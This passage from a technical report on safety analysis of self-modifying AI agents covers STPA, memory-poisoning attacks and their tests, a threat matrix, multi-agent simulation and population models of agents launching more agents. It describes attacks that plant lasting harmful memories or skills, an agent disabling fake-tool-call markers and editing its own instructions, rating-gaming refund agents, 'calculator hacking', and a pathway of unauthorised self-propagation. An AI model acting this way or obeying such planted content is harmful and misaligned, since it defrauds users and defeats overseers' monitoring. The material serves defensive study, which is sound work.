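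A second scenario arises because managers see satisfaction scores every day but refund totals only once a month. Suppose the agent handles 500 conversations a day and starts giving an unjustified $20 refund in 50 of them. The shop loses $1,000 a day, or about $30,000 before the monthly figures arrive. Meanwhile, satisfaction goes up, so the agent appears to be improving in the daily reports.

These scenarios lead to three safety requirements:

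- A separate program, which the agent cannot change, must check every refund against the order and the written policy before any money moves.
- The memory system must not save a refund as a success until that check has approved it.
- The shop must compare the agent's refund requests each day with those of a copy that has no memories, and switch the memory off if the gap exceeds a set limit.

The third requirement depends on having a safe state to return to. An empty memory is a reasonable one, because none of the models Shao and colleagues tested made an unsafe choice without memories. If the agent had been retrained instead, the shop would need a saved copy of earlier weights.

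An analyst should then repeat the third step for the agent's other actions. If the program blocks refunds, the agent may learn that discount codes or false promises also earn high ratings. The first list of unsafe control actions would not cover these actions.

### STPA applied to AI systems

Other researchers have used STPA to write rules for agents' tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues.

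Doshi and colleagues start from the loss of privacy and derive a requirement that emails must not include private reasons for a change. They restate this as a precise rule that data that must be kept private from a recipient must never flow into an email to that person. They propose that a program outside the agent intercept each tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user. They exhaustively searched action sequences up to a set length in a formal model, and found leaks without the rules and none with them. The guarantee depends on correct labels, because a program cannot block private data that nobody has labelled as private. They have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a working agent.

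They also argue that agents with a narrow task are easier to secure, because people can state precisely what they must not do. For example, the shop can write down a refund policy for its refund agent, but no comparable document covers everything a general assistant might be asked.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One of its unsafe control actions is that the oversight team stops an agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This could happen if an alert waits in a queue or the team needs someone's approval. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions during a 30-minute monitoring delay.

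They combined STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks for ways that ordinary variation in people's work could combine to create a hazard. Two of the resulting patterns directly concern adaptation. When the company upgrades its model, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitors remain calibrated to the old model. As the agent's code accumulates, it becomes part of the tests and examples people use to judge the agent's later work, so the agent's biases may end up in the checks meant to catch them.

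Both patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm that either occurs. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, and warn that other analysts could reach different results from the same documents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines this use of language models by applying STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. The hazards include a change between runs in the rules that guide the model, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to derive ethical requirements for AI systems by treating unfairness as a loss.

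### Where the method strains

STPA works best when people know what each controller is trying to achieve. An engineer sets a heater's target temperature, but a trained agent's goals come from its training and can't simply be looked up. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts for analysts. One entry describes an AI system that has goals its designers did not intend and obeys a command to stop only when stopping doesn't interfere with those goals.

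The prompt is a reminder to consider disobedience, but an analyst can't use it to find out which goals the system has learned. Some requirements work without that knowledge, such as the refund check, which works the same way whether the agent has learned to seek high ratings or only to imitate old conversations. Requirements that rely on an agent's own reports are weaker, because an agent with the wrong goals might report falsely.

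The extension also needs a boundary between the managed and managing systems, and some AI systems have no clear boundary. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent does the coding work and also rewrites the code of its successor. Agent 114 removed the markers that revealed fake tool calls. In Diemert and Weber's terms, the managed system disabled a probe. An analyst could still draw the boundary around whatever the agent cannot edit, such as the archive and the rules for choosing parents, but would have to move it again if a later version can edit those too.

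OpenAI's message board had no managing system when it began. A control structure drawn beforehand would have shown thousands of separate agents with no arrows between them. STPA could have exposed the risk only if someone had asked whether the agents could use the package store to communicate. Diemert and Weber accept that their method may not suit systems without the MAPE-K design. Barrett and colleagues leave self-modifying systems, groups of agents and systems with no single controller to future work.

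Having too many options to list is a problem mainly when nobody can describe their limits. Diemert and Weber point out that a type I system can have infinitely many options, such as every gain within a range, as long as engineers show that the whole range is safe. Projection in adaptive control keeps the gain within such a range. An agent's memory has no equivalent range. If the refund agent retrieves five of 100 saved conversations, there are about 75 million possible sets, and a small difference in wording could change its decision. Agents with this kind of memory therefore also need runtime checks, which a later section covers.

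Sometimes it is easier to limit what a system does than what it learns. The refund check has the same role as the heater's independent valve. If it is reliable and the agent can't get around it, the adaptation becomes type 0 for refunds, and the analyst no longer has to consider every possible memory. This works because a program can compare a payment with a written policy. Such a check would be much harder to build for the medical agent that reassured a user with a bullet wound and suggested deep breathing, because the same advice is harmless for most other people.

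## Mapping how attackers can work through learning and memory

The analysis of the refund agent assumed that its customers meant no harm. Suppose one of them is a fraudster who talks the agent into an unjustified refund and then gives it a top rating, so the memory system keeps the conversation as an example to copy. That ten-minute conversation then continues to influence the agent's refund decisions for as long as it stays in memory.

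If an agent keeps nothing between sessions, an attack on it ends with the session. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harmful input can last longer in an agent that changes itself. The agent may store the input as a memory or turn it into a tool, or the input may end up in data later used to train the model. It is hardest to remove once it has been trained into the model's weights.

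### How a stored attack works

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memories, describes memory with two operations. The agent saves something after each session t, and retrieves something before the next:

**Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)**

Here M is the memory, τ is the record of a session, and U is how the memory system saves that record, which may include summarising or merging. When a new task x arrives, the retrieval method ρ selects the text c that the agent reads. In the benchmark, an attacker alters what a tool returns in one session and leaves all later tool results alone, so any harm in later sessions must come through the memory.

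Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent saves the harmful text. If it does, there is a 4% chance in each later session that it retrieves the text and acts on it. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful session in the next 100 is:

**0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.49**

The chance of harm in the next session is 2%, so a tester who checks one or two sessions after the attack will probably see nothing wrong.

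*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows this kind of delay in commercial assistants. Malicious external content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store made-up facts about the user, which could influence answers after the content was gone. Warnings in the assistants' instructions helped some models more than others.

Routine maintenance does not reliably remove harmful memories that an attacker has planted. *MemPoison* (2026) planted such memories and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the system summarised, updated and forgot entries. The attack still worked most of the time. Summarising also reduced the agent's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81, so it damaged useful memories without reliably removing the harmful ones.

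An agent that saves and retrieves more memories is better at long tasks but easier to poison, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). The study also found that defences against prompt injection, where an attacker puts commands in text the agent reads, only partly protect the agent's memory.

Companies already try to influence AI assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, many of them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. The links opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and found that their effect varied between assistants and over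 time.

An attacker can also turn a defence that learns against the system it protects. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes itself a new rule after it observes an attack. The attacker carries out a real attack that leads the defence to write a bad rule, without modifying the stored rules directly. The rule blocks the original attack but also stops the agent from doing legitimate work. For example, a defence might respond to one malicious attachment by blocking every attachment from then on.

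### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a case study from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, describes how users quickly induced it to post antisemitic and other offensive messages. One command made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. Microsoft began deleting the worst posts, but had to take Tay offline less than 16 hours after releasing it.

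An attack that relies only on repetition ends when the user stops. But according to a case study by the US research organisation MITRE, reproduced in PromptRiskDB, the repeated phrases also entered the data Tay learned from, and Tay later used similar language with innocent users. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, some of Tay's offensive posts were not repeated at a user's request. The same report quotes Tay both calling feminism a cult and professing to love it, so Tay had not absorbed any consistent view.

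Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a personal blog, disputes the idea that ordinary abuse corrupted Tay. Its reconstruction from message-board posts shows users goading Tay for almost six hours before one stumbled on the repeat command at about 16:50 and another posted instructions five minutes later. On this account, Tay's weakness was one undocumented feature rather than its learning from the public in general.

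Lee reported for the BBC in *Tay* that Microsoft apologised but did not explain the vulnerability. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of what Tay posted came from learning, from repetition or from the public data Microsoft had built it on. The incident is good evidence that ordinary users can wreck a public chatbot within a day, but weaker evidence that they did so by changing what it had learned.

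### Five modules and five stages

Lin and colleagues organise attacks in a grid, the Module-Lifecycle Attack Surface matrix. Its rows are the parts of an agent that can change:

- The brain is the language model itself, meaning its weights.
- Cognitive resources are the text the model reads as it works, such as instructions, memories, worked examples and user profiles.
- Execution covers the tools and skills that the agent can run as code.
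- Self-design covers the agent's own structure, including its workflow, its permissions and the code that controls how it changes.
- The collective is the group of agents it works with, including what they share and whom they trust.

Each column is a stage that a change goes through. Three of these stages match the proposing, selecting and committing steps that Chen and colleagues find in an update rule.

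| Stage | What happens | What an attacker might influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Developers set the starting weights, memories, tools and goals | A model, dataset or tool that they download |
| Propose | The agent generates possible changes from its experience | Conversations, documents and tool results |
| Evaluate | A score or judge decides which changes to keep | Ratings, test data or the judge |
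| Commit | The system writes the change into its lasting state, and may pass it to other agents | Shared memories and the process of copying or merging |
| Serve | The changed agent works for users and gathers new experience | Requests and data that it meets in use |

For each of the matrix's 25 cells, an analyst asks what an attacker could reach there, what they could do with it, and how the agent's ability to change itself would make the result worse.

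**Cognitive resources at the propose stage.** The agent writes its memories at this stage. An attacker only has to talk to the agent or place a document where the agent will read it, because the agent's summarising step then creates the harmful memory. Restricting who can edit the memory store doesn't prevent this. Filters can inspect each new entry, but Lin and colleagues argue that they become less effective over time. Once a harmful memory changes the agent's behaviour, the agent's records of later sessions reflect that behaviour too, so the original entry no longer stands out.

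**Self-design at the commit stage.** Each version of the agent passes its structure to the next, and a safety check may get slightly weaker each time. If compliance with safety rules falls by 1% per version, it falls by about 40% over 50 versions, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. An alarm set to go off at a 2% drop from the previous version would never go off, but one that measured the drop from the original would go off at the third version. An attacker could cause this decline with a series of small changes, but it can also happen without an attacker.

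**The collective at the propose stage.** Agents in a group may adopt lessons or tools from each other. Lin and colleagues cite ClawWorm, an experiment in which a self-spreading attack passed from one agent to another in 64.5% of 1,800 trials. At that rate, the attack would spread if each infected agent exposed two others, infecting 1.29 on average, but would eventually die out if each exposed only one. Limiting the connections between agents can therefore contain an attack that individual agents often fail to resist.

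### What an attacker has to reach

The matrix comes with five levels of access. At the first, an attacker can only use the agent as any customer would. At the second, they can plant content in web pages, documents or other data that the agent retrieves. At the third, they can influence the scores that decide which changes are kept. At the fourth, they can tamper with the supply chain by altering a model, dataset or tool before the developer installs it. At the fifth, they control or impersonate another agent in the group. One person can have several kinds of access. The fraudster at the shop has the first as a customer and the third because they rate the conversation.

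Lin and colleagues claim that self-modification narrows the gap between these levels. Lasting control over an agent's state used to require an attack on the supply chain. If an agent learns from use, an ordinary user can gain that control with a single input, provided the input passes evaluation and the agent saves it.

This point is sound for how long an attack can last, but less useful for judging how many people it affects. Someone who tampers with a popular model affects everyone who installs it. A harmful memory in one person's assistant affects only that person, unless the memory is shared. The shop's agent shares its memory across customers, so one customer could affect all the others. Retraining on user data, as Cursor does with Composer, could spread an attack even more widely, but one user's conversations would be a tiny part of the training data.

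### How much the ratings mean

Lin and colleagues rate 17 of the 25 cells critical, which they define as having no effective defence. They rate seven high, meaning current defences are insufficient, and consider only one partly mitigated. All five self-design cells are critical, because an agent that can rewrite its own structure can also rewrite the safeguards in it.

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement. They give no scoring procedure and don't report whether independent raters would agree. The key to their diagram also has five severity levels, but the text uses three. Their catalogue of 58 threats is easier to check because it lists the access each threat needs and its source. Twelve of the threats need no attacker, including the safety loss that Shao and colleagues measured.

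### The test of Hermes and OpenClaw

To test the matrix, Lin and colleagues compared two popular open-source assistants, both running on GPT-5. In Hermes, made by Nous Research, a background process reviews conversations and writes new skills as executable code without asking for approval. OpenClaw queues proposed changes and applies them only after the user approves them.

The researchers ran 40 test attacks three times each. Ten targeted integrity (correct behaviour), ten confidentiality (the system's secrets), ten availability (continued service) and ten privacy (users' personal data). The researchers call the attacks standardised, but they don't cite an outside collection as the source or give a rule for choosing them.

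| Route | Security scanner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, skills it writes for itself | Not used | All 40 attacks persisted |
| Hermes, skills installed from its hub | Used | Scanner blocked 1 of 40 |
| OpenClaw | Not needed for the result | All 40 waited for the user's approval |

The scanner stopped only one attack, which came through the installation route, although the paper's abstract wrongly places it on the self-learning route. It flagged three other attacks in some runs but didn't stop them. Scanning the skills Hermes writes itself would therefore probably have helped very little, especially since the code Hermes wrote when it turned a malicious request into a skill often looked like an ordinary utility.

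Some cases did not require an obviously malicious request. In one, a user confided that they were stressed at work and sleeping badly. In response, Hermes created a skill that checked conversations for signs of the user's psychological state, and kept the skill for later sessions.

All 40 attacks persisted in Hermes, which shows that many kinds of attack can persist there. They were not a random sample of all possible attacks, so the result doesn't give a general rate of persistence. If they had been, 40 out of 40 would imply with 95% confidence that more than 92% of attacks persist. Persisting means only that Hermes saved the harmful skill. *MemoryDojo* applies a stricter test by measuring whether the agent carries out the attacker's aim in a session.

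OpenClaw's perfect result has a similar limit. The test ended at the approval queue, so it did not measure how often users would approve a harmful skill that looked useful. Someone who sees dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. An agent on OpenClaw once edited its own instructions for two weeks before anyone noticed, so the result applies only to the route the researchers tested.

Even so, the queue stopped attacks aimed at cells that Lin and colleagues rate critical, including changes to the agent's own structure. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that those cells have no effective defence. It may be more accurate to say that no automatic defence works well enough to replace human approval.

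Hermes and OpenClaw differ in whether they store code or data, how they clean up memories, and what they scan, as well as in their approach to learning. Lin and colleagues say their comparison isolates the effect of the approach to learning, but they did not vary these other differences one at a time. In one place they count seven matrix cells that Hermes opens to attack, and in another they count four, compared with two for OpenClaw. The finding about approval is much better supported than any claim about how many times larger Hermes's attack surface is.

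### How the matrix compares with general lists

Security teams more often start from a general list. In December 2025, OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), which covers the risks to AI agents that more than 100 contributors judged most critical. One entry, ASI06, is memory and context poisoning. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security company's summary, includes the gradual drift of memory after repeated small contaminations, and recommends letting unverified memory entries expire. OWASP's list therefore addresses change over time, at least for memory.

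MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a much larger catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under 16 attacker goals, such as gaining access, avoiding detection and stealing data. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies in it.

One of the 16 headings is persistence, meaning that the attacker keeps a foothold through restarts and other interruptions. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry describes attacks that lastingly change an agent's behaviour through the text it works from, and its *Memory* entry covers changes that carry over to future chats. The *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* entry covers tampering with tools the agent already has, whereas in Hermes the agent wrote the harmful tool itself.

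ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which the matrix does not. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

| | OWASP's agentic list | ATLAS | The matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised by | Ten major risks | The attacker's aim | The part that changes and the stage of the change |
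| Basis | Judgement of many contributors | Research, exercises and real incidents | One team's analysis and a case study |
| Change over time | Memory drift, within one entry | Persistence, as one aim among 16 | Considered in every cell |
| Main gap | Does not follow a change through the adaptation loop | Does not separate proposing, evaluating and committing a change | No grade of evidence or estimate of likelihood |

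All three can make an attack look more self-contained than it is. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises schemes that examine an agent's components separately, because the most dangerous threats often arise where components meet. It sorts threats by the agent's autonomy instead, from reasoning to acting to working in groups. In this scheme, a false belief leads to a wrong action once the agent has tools, and to widespread misinformation once it works with other agents. The matrix can show the same path if the analyst draws lines between its cells.

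### From a filled matrix to priorities and tests

A team can begin by crossing out the cells that don't apply. For the shop's refund agent, which has fixed weights and works alone, those are most of the brain row and the whole collective row. For each remaining cell, the team lists the untrusted inputs that reach it and the least access an attacker would need. It can then look up similar techniques in ATLAS to see whether anyone has used them outside research.

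Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling recommends ranking the failures it identifies by impact and using likelihood to decide how to respond. Multiplying the two, as risk managers often do, can make a severe but rare failure look unimportant. In a service with two billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens 2,000 times a day. A person may need to review rare, severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls. The guidance also tells teams to decide early what the system must never do.

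For the refund agent, the highest priorities might look like this:

| Cell | Access needed | Possible harm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive resources, propose | Customer | The agent copies one fraudulent refund for other customers | Plant one bad conversation, then run ordinary ones |
| Cognitive resources, evaluate | Customer who gives ratings | False ratings keep bad examples in use | Repeat the test with high, low and shuffled ratings |
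| Execution, serve | Anyone whose text the agent reads | A hidden instruction triggers a payment | Put a harmless marked instruction in a test document, with payments disabled |

The separate program that checks refunds against the shop's policy would reduce the impact of all three, because it blocks the payment whatever the agent has learned. The team could then move on to harms the program does not cover, such as false promises or one customer's details appearing in another's conversation.

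Tests of stored attacks have to run across sessions. Following *MemoryDojo*, the team would introduce the harmful input once, then count how often the agent causes harm in later sessions without intervening again. A second copy of the agent should go through the same sessions without the harmful input, so that the team doesn't blame the attack for mistakes the agent would have made anyway. The tests should also last long enough for the memory system to summarise and delete entries. If the team records separately whether the agent saved, retrieved and acted on the input, the team can tell which step to fix.

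Ready-made tests are still limited. MITRE (2026) reports that it is developing playbooks that imitate attacks on AI systems and plans to release the code through ATLAS. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, so a team worried about attacks through memory or tools the system writes for itself will probably need to design its own tests.

The team should also test recovery, for example by deleting the original harmful memory and rerunning the later sessions, since the agent may already have copied the contents into a summary, a tool or training data. To find those copies, the team needs a record of where each change came from. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping one, and placing the most important safety rules where the agent cannot modify them. If the agent has a defence that learns, the team should count how many legitimate requests the defence refuses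 after an attack, as well as how many harmful ones it stops.

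## Simulation and population models for risks no single part shows

Some risks appear only when the parts of a system run together, because they depend on how many agents there are, how they connect and what has already happened between them. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while the 1,200 on OpenAI's message board could form 719,400. Each agent also acts on the messages and events it has seen, and Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction than it did at the start. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), a review, lists sudden growth and cascading failure among the behaviors that AI systems share with other complex systems.

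To study risks that no single part of a system shows, assessors can run the agents together in a simulated environment, use equations to model the size of the agent population, or write out a sequence of events that would lead to harm and watch for its early steps.

### Building a simulation

In a multi-agent simulation, the agents are real but their surroundings are artificial. Take the retailer whose stock agent and cash-flow agent fought over orders. According to Reid and colleagues, a simulation of this system would have to represent four things:

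- The environment includes the sales, deliveries and prices that the agents observe and affect. Programmers can write its rules from knowledge of the business, or a language model can narrate what happens.
- The agents need the same models, instructions, memory and tools that they will have in use.
- The infrastructure includes the message systems and databases through which they interact.
- The controls include spending limits, approvals and monitoring.

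A simulation can miss a failure if it leaves out part of the agents' environment. Without the approval rule, the stock agent would have had no reason to split its orders. OpenAI's agents built their message board in a store of software packages, which someone designing a simulation might easily have left out as a technical detail.

Small changes to the agents matter too. Reid and colleagues consider an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool effectively a different agent. They suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning to check whether the group still behaves the same way.

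For the retailer, an assessor could simulate several months of purchasing and record both the company's profit and whether each agent meets its target. If both agents meet their targets while profit falls and split orders increase, the simulation has revealed the conflict before it costs the company money.

### Finding tipping points and rare failures

An assessor can look for a tipping point by changing one condition in steps and running the simulation many times at each step. Suppose the failure rate is 1% with 8 or 16 agents but 30% with 32. The assessor would then test sizes between 16 and 32 to find where the failure rate rises. The assessor could also cut a communication channel, create a surge in demand or add a malfunctioning agent. To study conformity, the assessor could vary how many agents support a wrong answer and record when the others adopt it.

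Detecting rare failures takes many simulation runs. If a failure occurs in 0.2% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. An assessor needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Reid and colleagues recommend provoking rare failures instead of waiting for them. In their supply-chain example, a forecasting agent misreads a figure and the error spreads to the other agents. An assessor can insert this error deliberately, then measure how much money the other agents waste and how long a human manager takes to trace the cause.

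Suppose the forecaster makes such a mistake once in 1,000 reports, and the other agents act on it in 40 of 100 runs where the assessor inserts it. The estimated rate of the whole failure is:

**0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 0.04%**

That failure would probably take thousands of ordinary runs to appear. Inserting a mistake deliberately is faster, but this works only for mistakes someone thinks of, and the inserted mistake has to resemble those the forecaster makes.

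### From simulation to monitored use

Because a simulation always leaves something out, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each of which exposes the organisation to slightly more harm. The retailer might apply them as follows:

| Stage | What the retailer could do | What it might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Give the agents simple conflicts between stock and cash | Failures caused by messy real information |
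| Sandboxed testing | Use realistic orders and software, with no connection to suppliers | Suppliers' real reactions |
| Pilot | Let the agents order a few products under close supervision | Conflicts that the supervisors quietly prevent |
| Full deployment with monitoring | Let the agents order everything, and watch profit and split orders | Failures that none of the monitored measures reflect |

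If the results of two stages disagree, the team should find out why before continuing. Good pilot results are weaker evidence than they look if people corrected the agents throughout, since fewer people will do so after full deployment.

A more realistic simulation doesn't necessarily predict better. It has more settings that someone must match to the real system, and people may trust it too much. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulator based on one AI model's real attempt at a task in one city. In the simulator, long rides almost always ran late, and workers' first requests for an item failed more often than they had in reality. One model, Sol, simulated the world, graded the trials and was the main agent under test. The researchers had built in the obstacles the original model met, so an agent that repeated its choices met them too, and a similar failure was only weak evidence that the simulator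 was realistic. The researchers report no evidence that the simulator's scores predict how an agent would do with real workers.

### The safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest a simple correction for the gap between simulation and reality. The assessor multiplies the simulated failure rate, p, by a safety factor, n:

**estimated deployment rate = p × n**

For example, if 0.2% of simulated orders fail and the assessor chooses a factor of 5, the estimate is 1%. A retailer that places 10,000 orders a day would then plan for 100 failures a day instead of 20. The factor should be smaller for a well-tested simulation of a restricted setting and larger for a complex one.

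This advice doesn't specify whether the safety factor should be 2, 5 or 50. Bridge designers can base their safety factors on tests of materials and records of past failures, but assessors have no comparable basis for a group of agents until someone compares simulated and real failure rates across several deployments.

OpenAI has made this comparison for single models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to estimate how often the new model would misbehave, then compared the estimates with its behaviour after release. The estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

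The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. A safety factor of 5 would have raised the estimate to only 8.5.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

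These results don't give a factor for groups of agents, because the researchers simulated only one reply at a time in ordinary chats. In a group, a small error in the first round could change every later round.

The direction of the error can also vary with task difficulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a comparison of simulated and real customers by Seshadri and colleagues, in which simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Multiplying all the estimates by a single factor above 1 would correct them for one kind of task and worsen them for the other. The agents' success rates also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

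Multiplication also does not help when the simulation produces no failures, because five times zero is zero. An assessor can instead multiply the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the data. With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, that rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence, so a factor of 5 gives 1.5%. This still assumes that the simulation can produce the failure. If a failure appears only in groups larger than the assessor tested, more runs at the smaller size will not reveal it.

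### A population that grows only when it is large

Population models can help with failures that depend on population size. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a population model to study the danger of agents breaking into computers and using them to run more agents.

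In these population models, a system counts as a member only if it is active and can help add others. An existing agent that joins the group counts, but a copied weight file doesn't count until someone or something runs it. A controlling agent and its helpers count as one member if they act as one system.

Suppose each of N agents works alone. In each round, an agent succeeds with probability q and then adds an average of κ new agents, while a fraction μ of the population is lost. The expected change is:

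**change in N per round = N × (κq − μ)**

If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, the population grows only if the success rate q is above 20%. If q is 10%, the population shrinks by 10% a round, whether it has 16 members or 16,000.

Cooperation changes this result. If the agents pool their discoveries, a larger group is more likely to succeed, so Crawley and Tanaka replace q with p(N), the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds:

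**p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)**

Here N₀ is the size of the group that someone has tested, p₀ is its success rate, and β measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. A successful attempt adds κN agents. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens above a critical size:

**critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)**

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. With β at 0.035 and μ/κ at 0.2, the critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. Doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises the success rate only to 12.2%, a change that a tester could easily dismiss. Yet a group of 500 would grow, with no individual agent any more capable.

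Animals that depend on cooperation can die out if their population falls below a certain size, even when conditions would support a larger one. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

### How well anyone could measure the threshold

An assessor would need the success rate at several group sizes, the number of agents that a success can support, and the rate at which defenders remove agents. Small errors in these figures can greatly change the estimated critical size. If the laboratory saw 10 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could reasonably range from about 6% to 17%. With everything else unchanged, the critical size could then range from about 46 to 1,600 agents.

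The model also assumes that communication doesn't become a bottleneck, that computing power doesn't run out, and that large groups are no easier to catch than small ones. The last assumption seems doubtful, since more agents usually leave more traces. If defenders removed 25% of the agents each round instead of 20%, the critical size in the example would rise from 463 to about 2,900.

Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy model and do not claim that any current population is near a threshold. They base the shape of p(N) partly on software tasks in which success rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Those experiments did not measure agents' ability to add more agents. The model is therefore better evidence that small tests can mislead than that any particular number of agents, such as 463, is dangerous.

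Crawley and Tanaka propose gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments and re-estimating the threshold for each new model. They found published results on groups doing cybersecurity tasks only for up to 16 agents, although OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

### Do AI agents form populations?

Ecologists built their models for organisms that reproduce and compete for limited resources. An operator usually decides how many AI agents to run, within a budget, so a model of natural growth could give precise but irrelevant results.

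This objection is only partly right about Crawley and Tanaka's model. The model requires additions and losses but not competition or inherited differences, and recruits count as additions. OpenAI's message board grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had already launched. However, recruitment stops when no agents remain to join, but the model assumes the supply never runs short.

An assessor should therefore check for a way to add members before calculating a growth rate. Rana and Singh, who recommend that assessors check five properties, cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompts, helpers, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. That agent adapts, but if its helpers only act as parts of it, Crawley and Tanaka would count one member. In that case, a hazard analysis of the agent's memory would be more useful than a population model.

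Where AI agents can launch other agents, the total number running may be a poor warning sign. *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems* notes that surveys of animal numbers often detect a decline late and seldom show what to do about it. Changes in births and deaths can give earlier warning. For AI agents, the equivalents would be successful unauthorised launches and the time defenders take to remove each agent.

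### Writing down a pathway to harm

An operator can't tell from a growth rate which events to watch for, so an assessor also needs to describe how the harm would happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses an established definition of risk that combines a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A pathway model describes the scenario.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts with a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps and conditions that connect them. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin often treats a capability as the hazard. For an adaptive system, it helps to include in the hazard the access that makes the capability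 dangerous, since an operator may be able to remove the access without changing the model.

The following pathway is an illustration for a group of agents that might launch others without permission:

| Step | Observable sign | Response prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: agents share a writable folder and can reach keys for cloud computing | A review of permissions finds both | Remove one or both |
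| Agents pool ways to gain access | Folder names or files contain messages to other agents | Pause the run and close the folder |
| Event: the group starts unauthorised agents | Running agents don't match the launch records | Cancel the keys and isolate the machines |
| New agents appear faster than defenders remove them | Daily launches exceed removals | Shut down the shared network |
| Consequence: the agents attack other organisations, and the operator can't stop them | Victims report attacks, or agents return after removal | Warn the victims and call in outside help |

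A flowchart suits a chain of events better than a feedback loop, in which a later step strengthens an earlier one. Chin recommends STPA and similar methods for risks that involve feedback loops. Diagrams of interacting agents also lack an agreed meaning. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) introduces a notation for them, but its rules cover only how to draw a diagram, not what behaviour follows from it, so two analysts could draw the same diagram and expect different outcomes.

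### Indications and warning

Intelligence analysts have a method for linking the steps before a threat to observable signs. In the United States it dates from the early Cold War, when analysts watched for troop movements and preparations for missile launches. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, such as an unauthorised agent running, and an indication is evidence that it has happened, such as a log entry showing that one ran.

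They propose seven indicators of a loss of control:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
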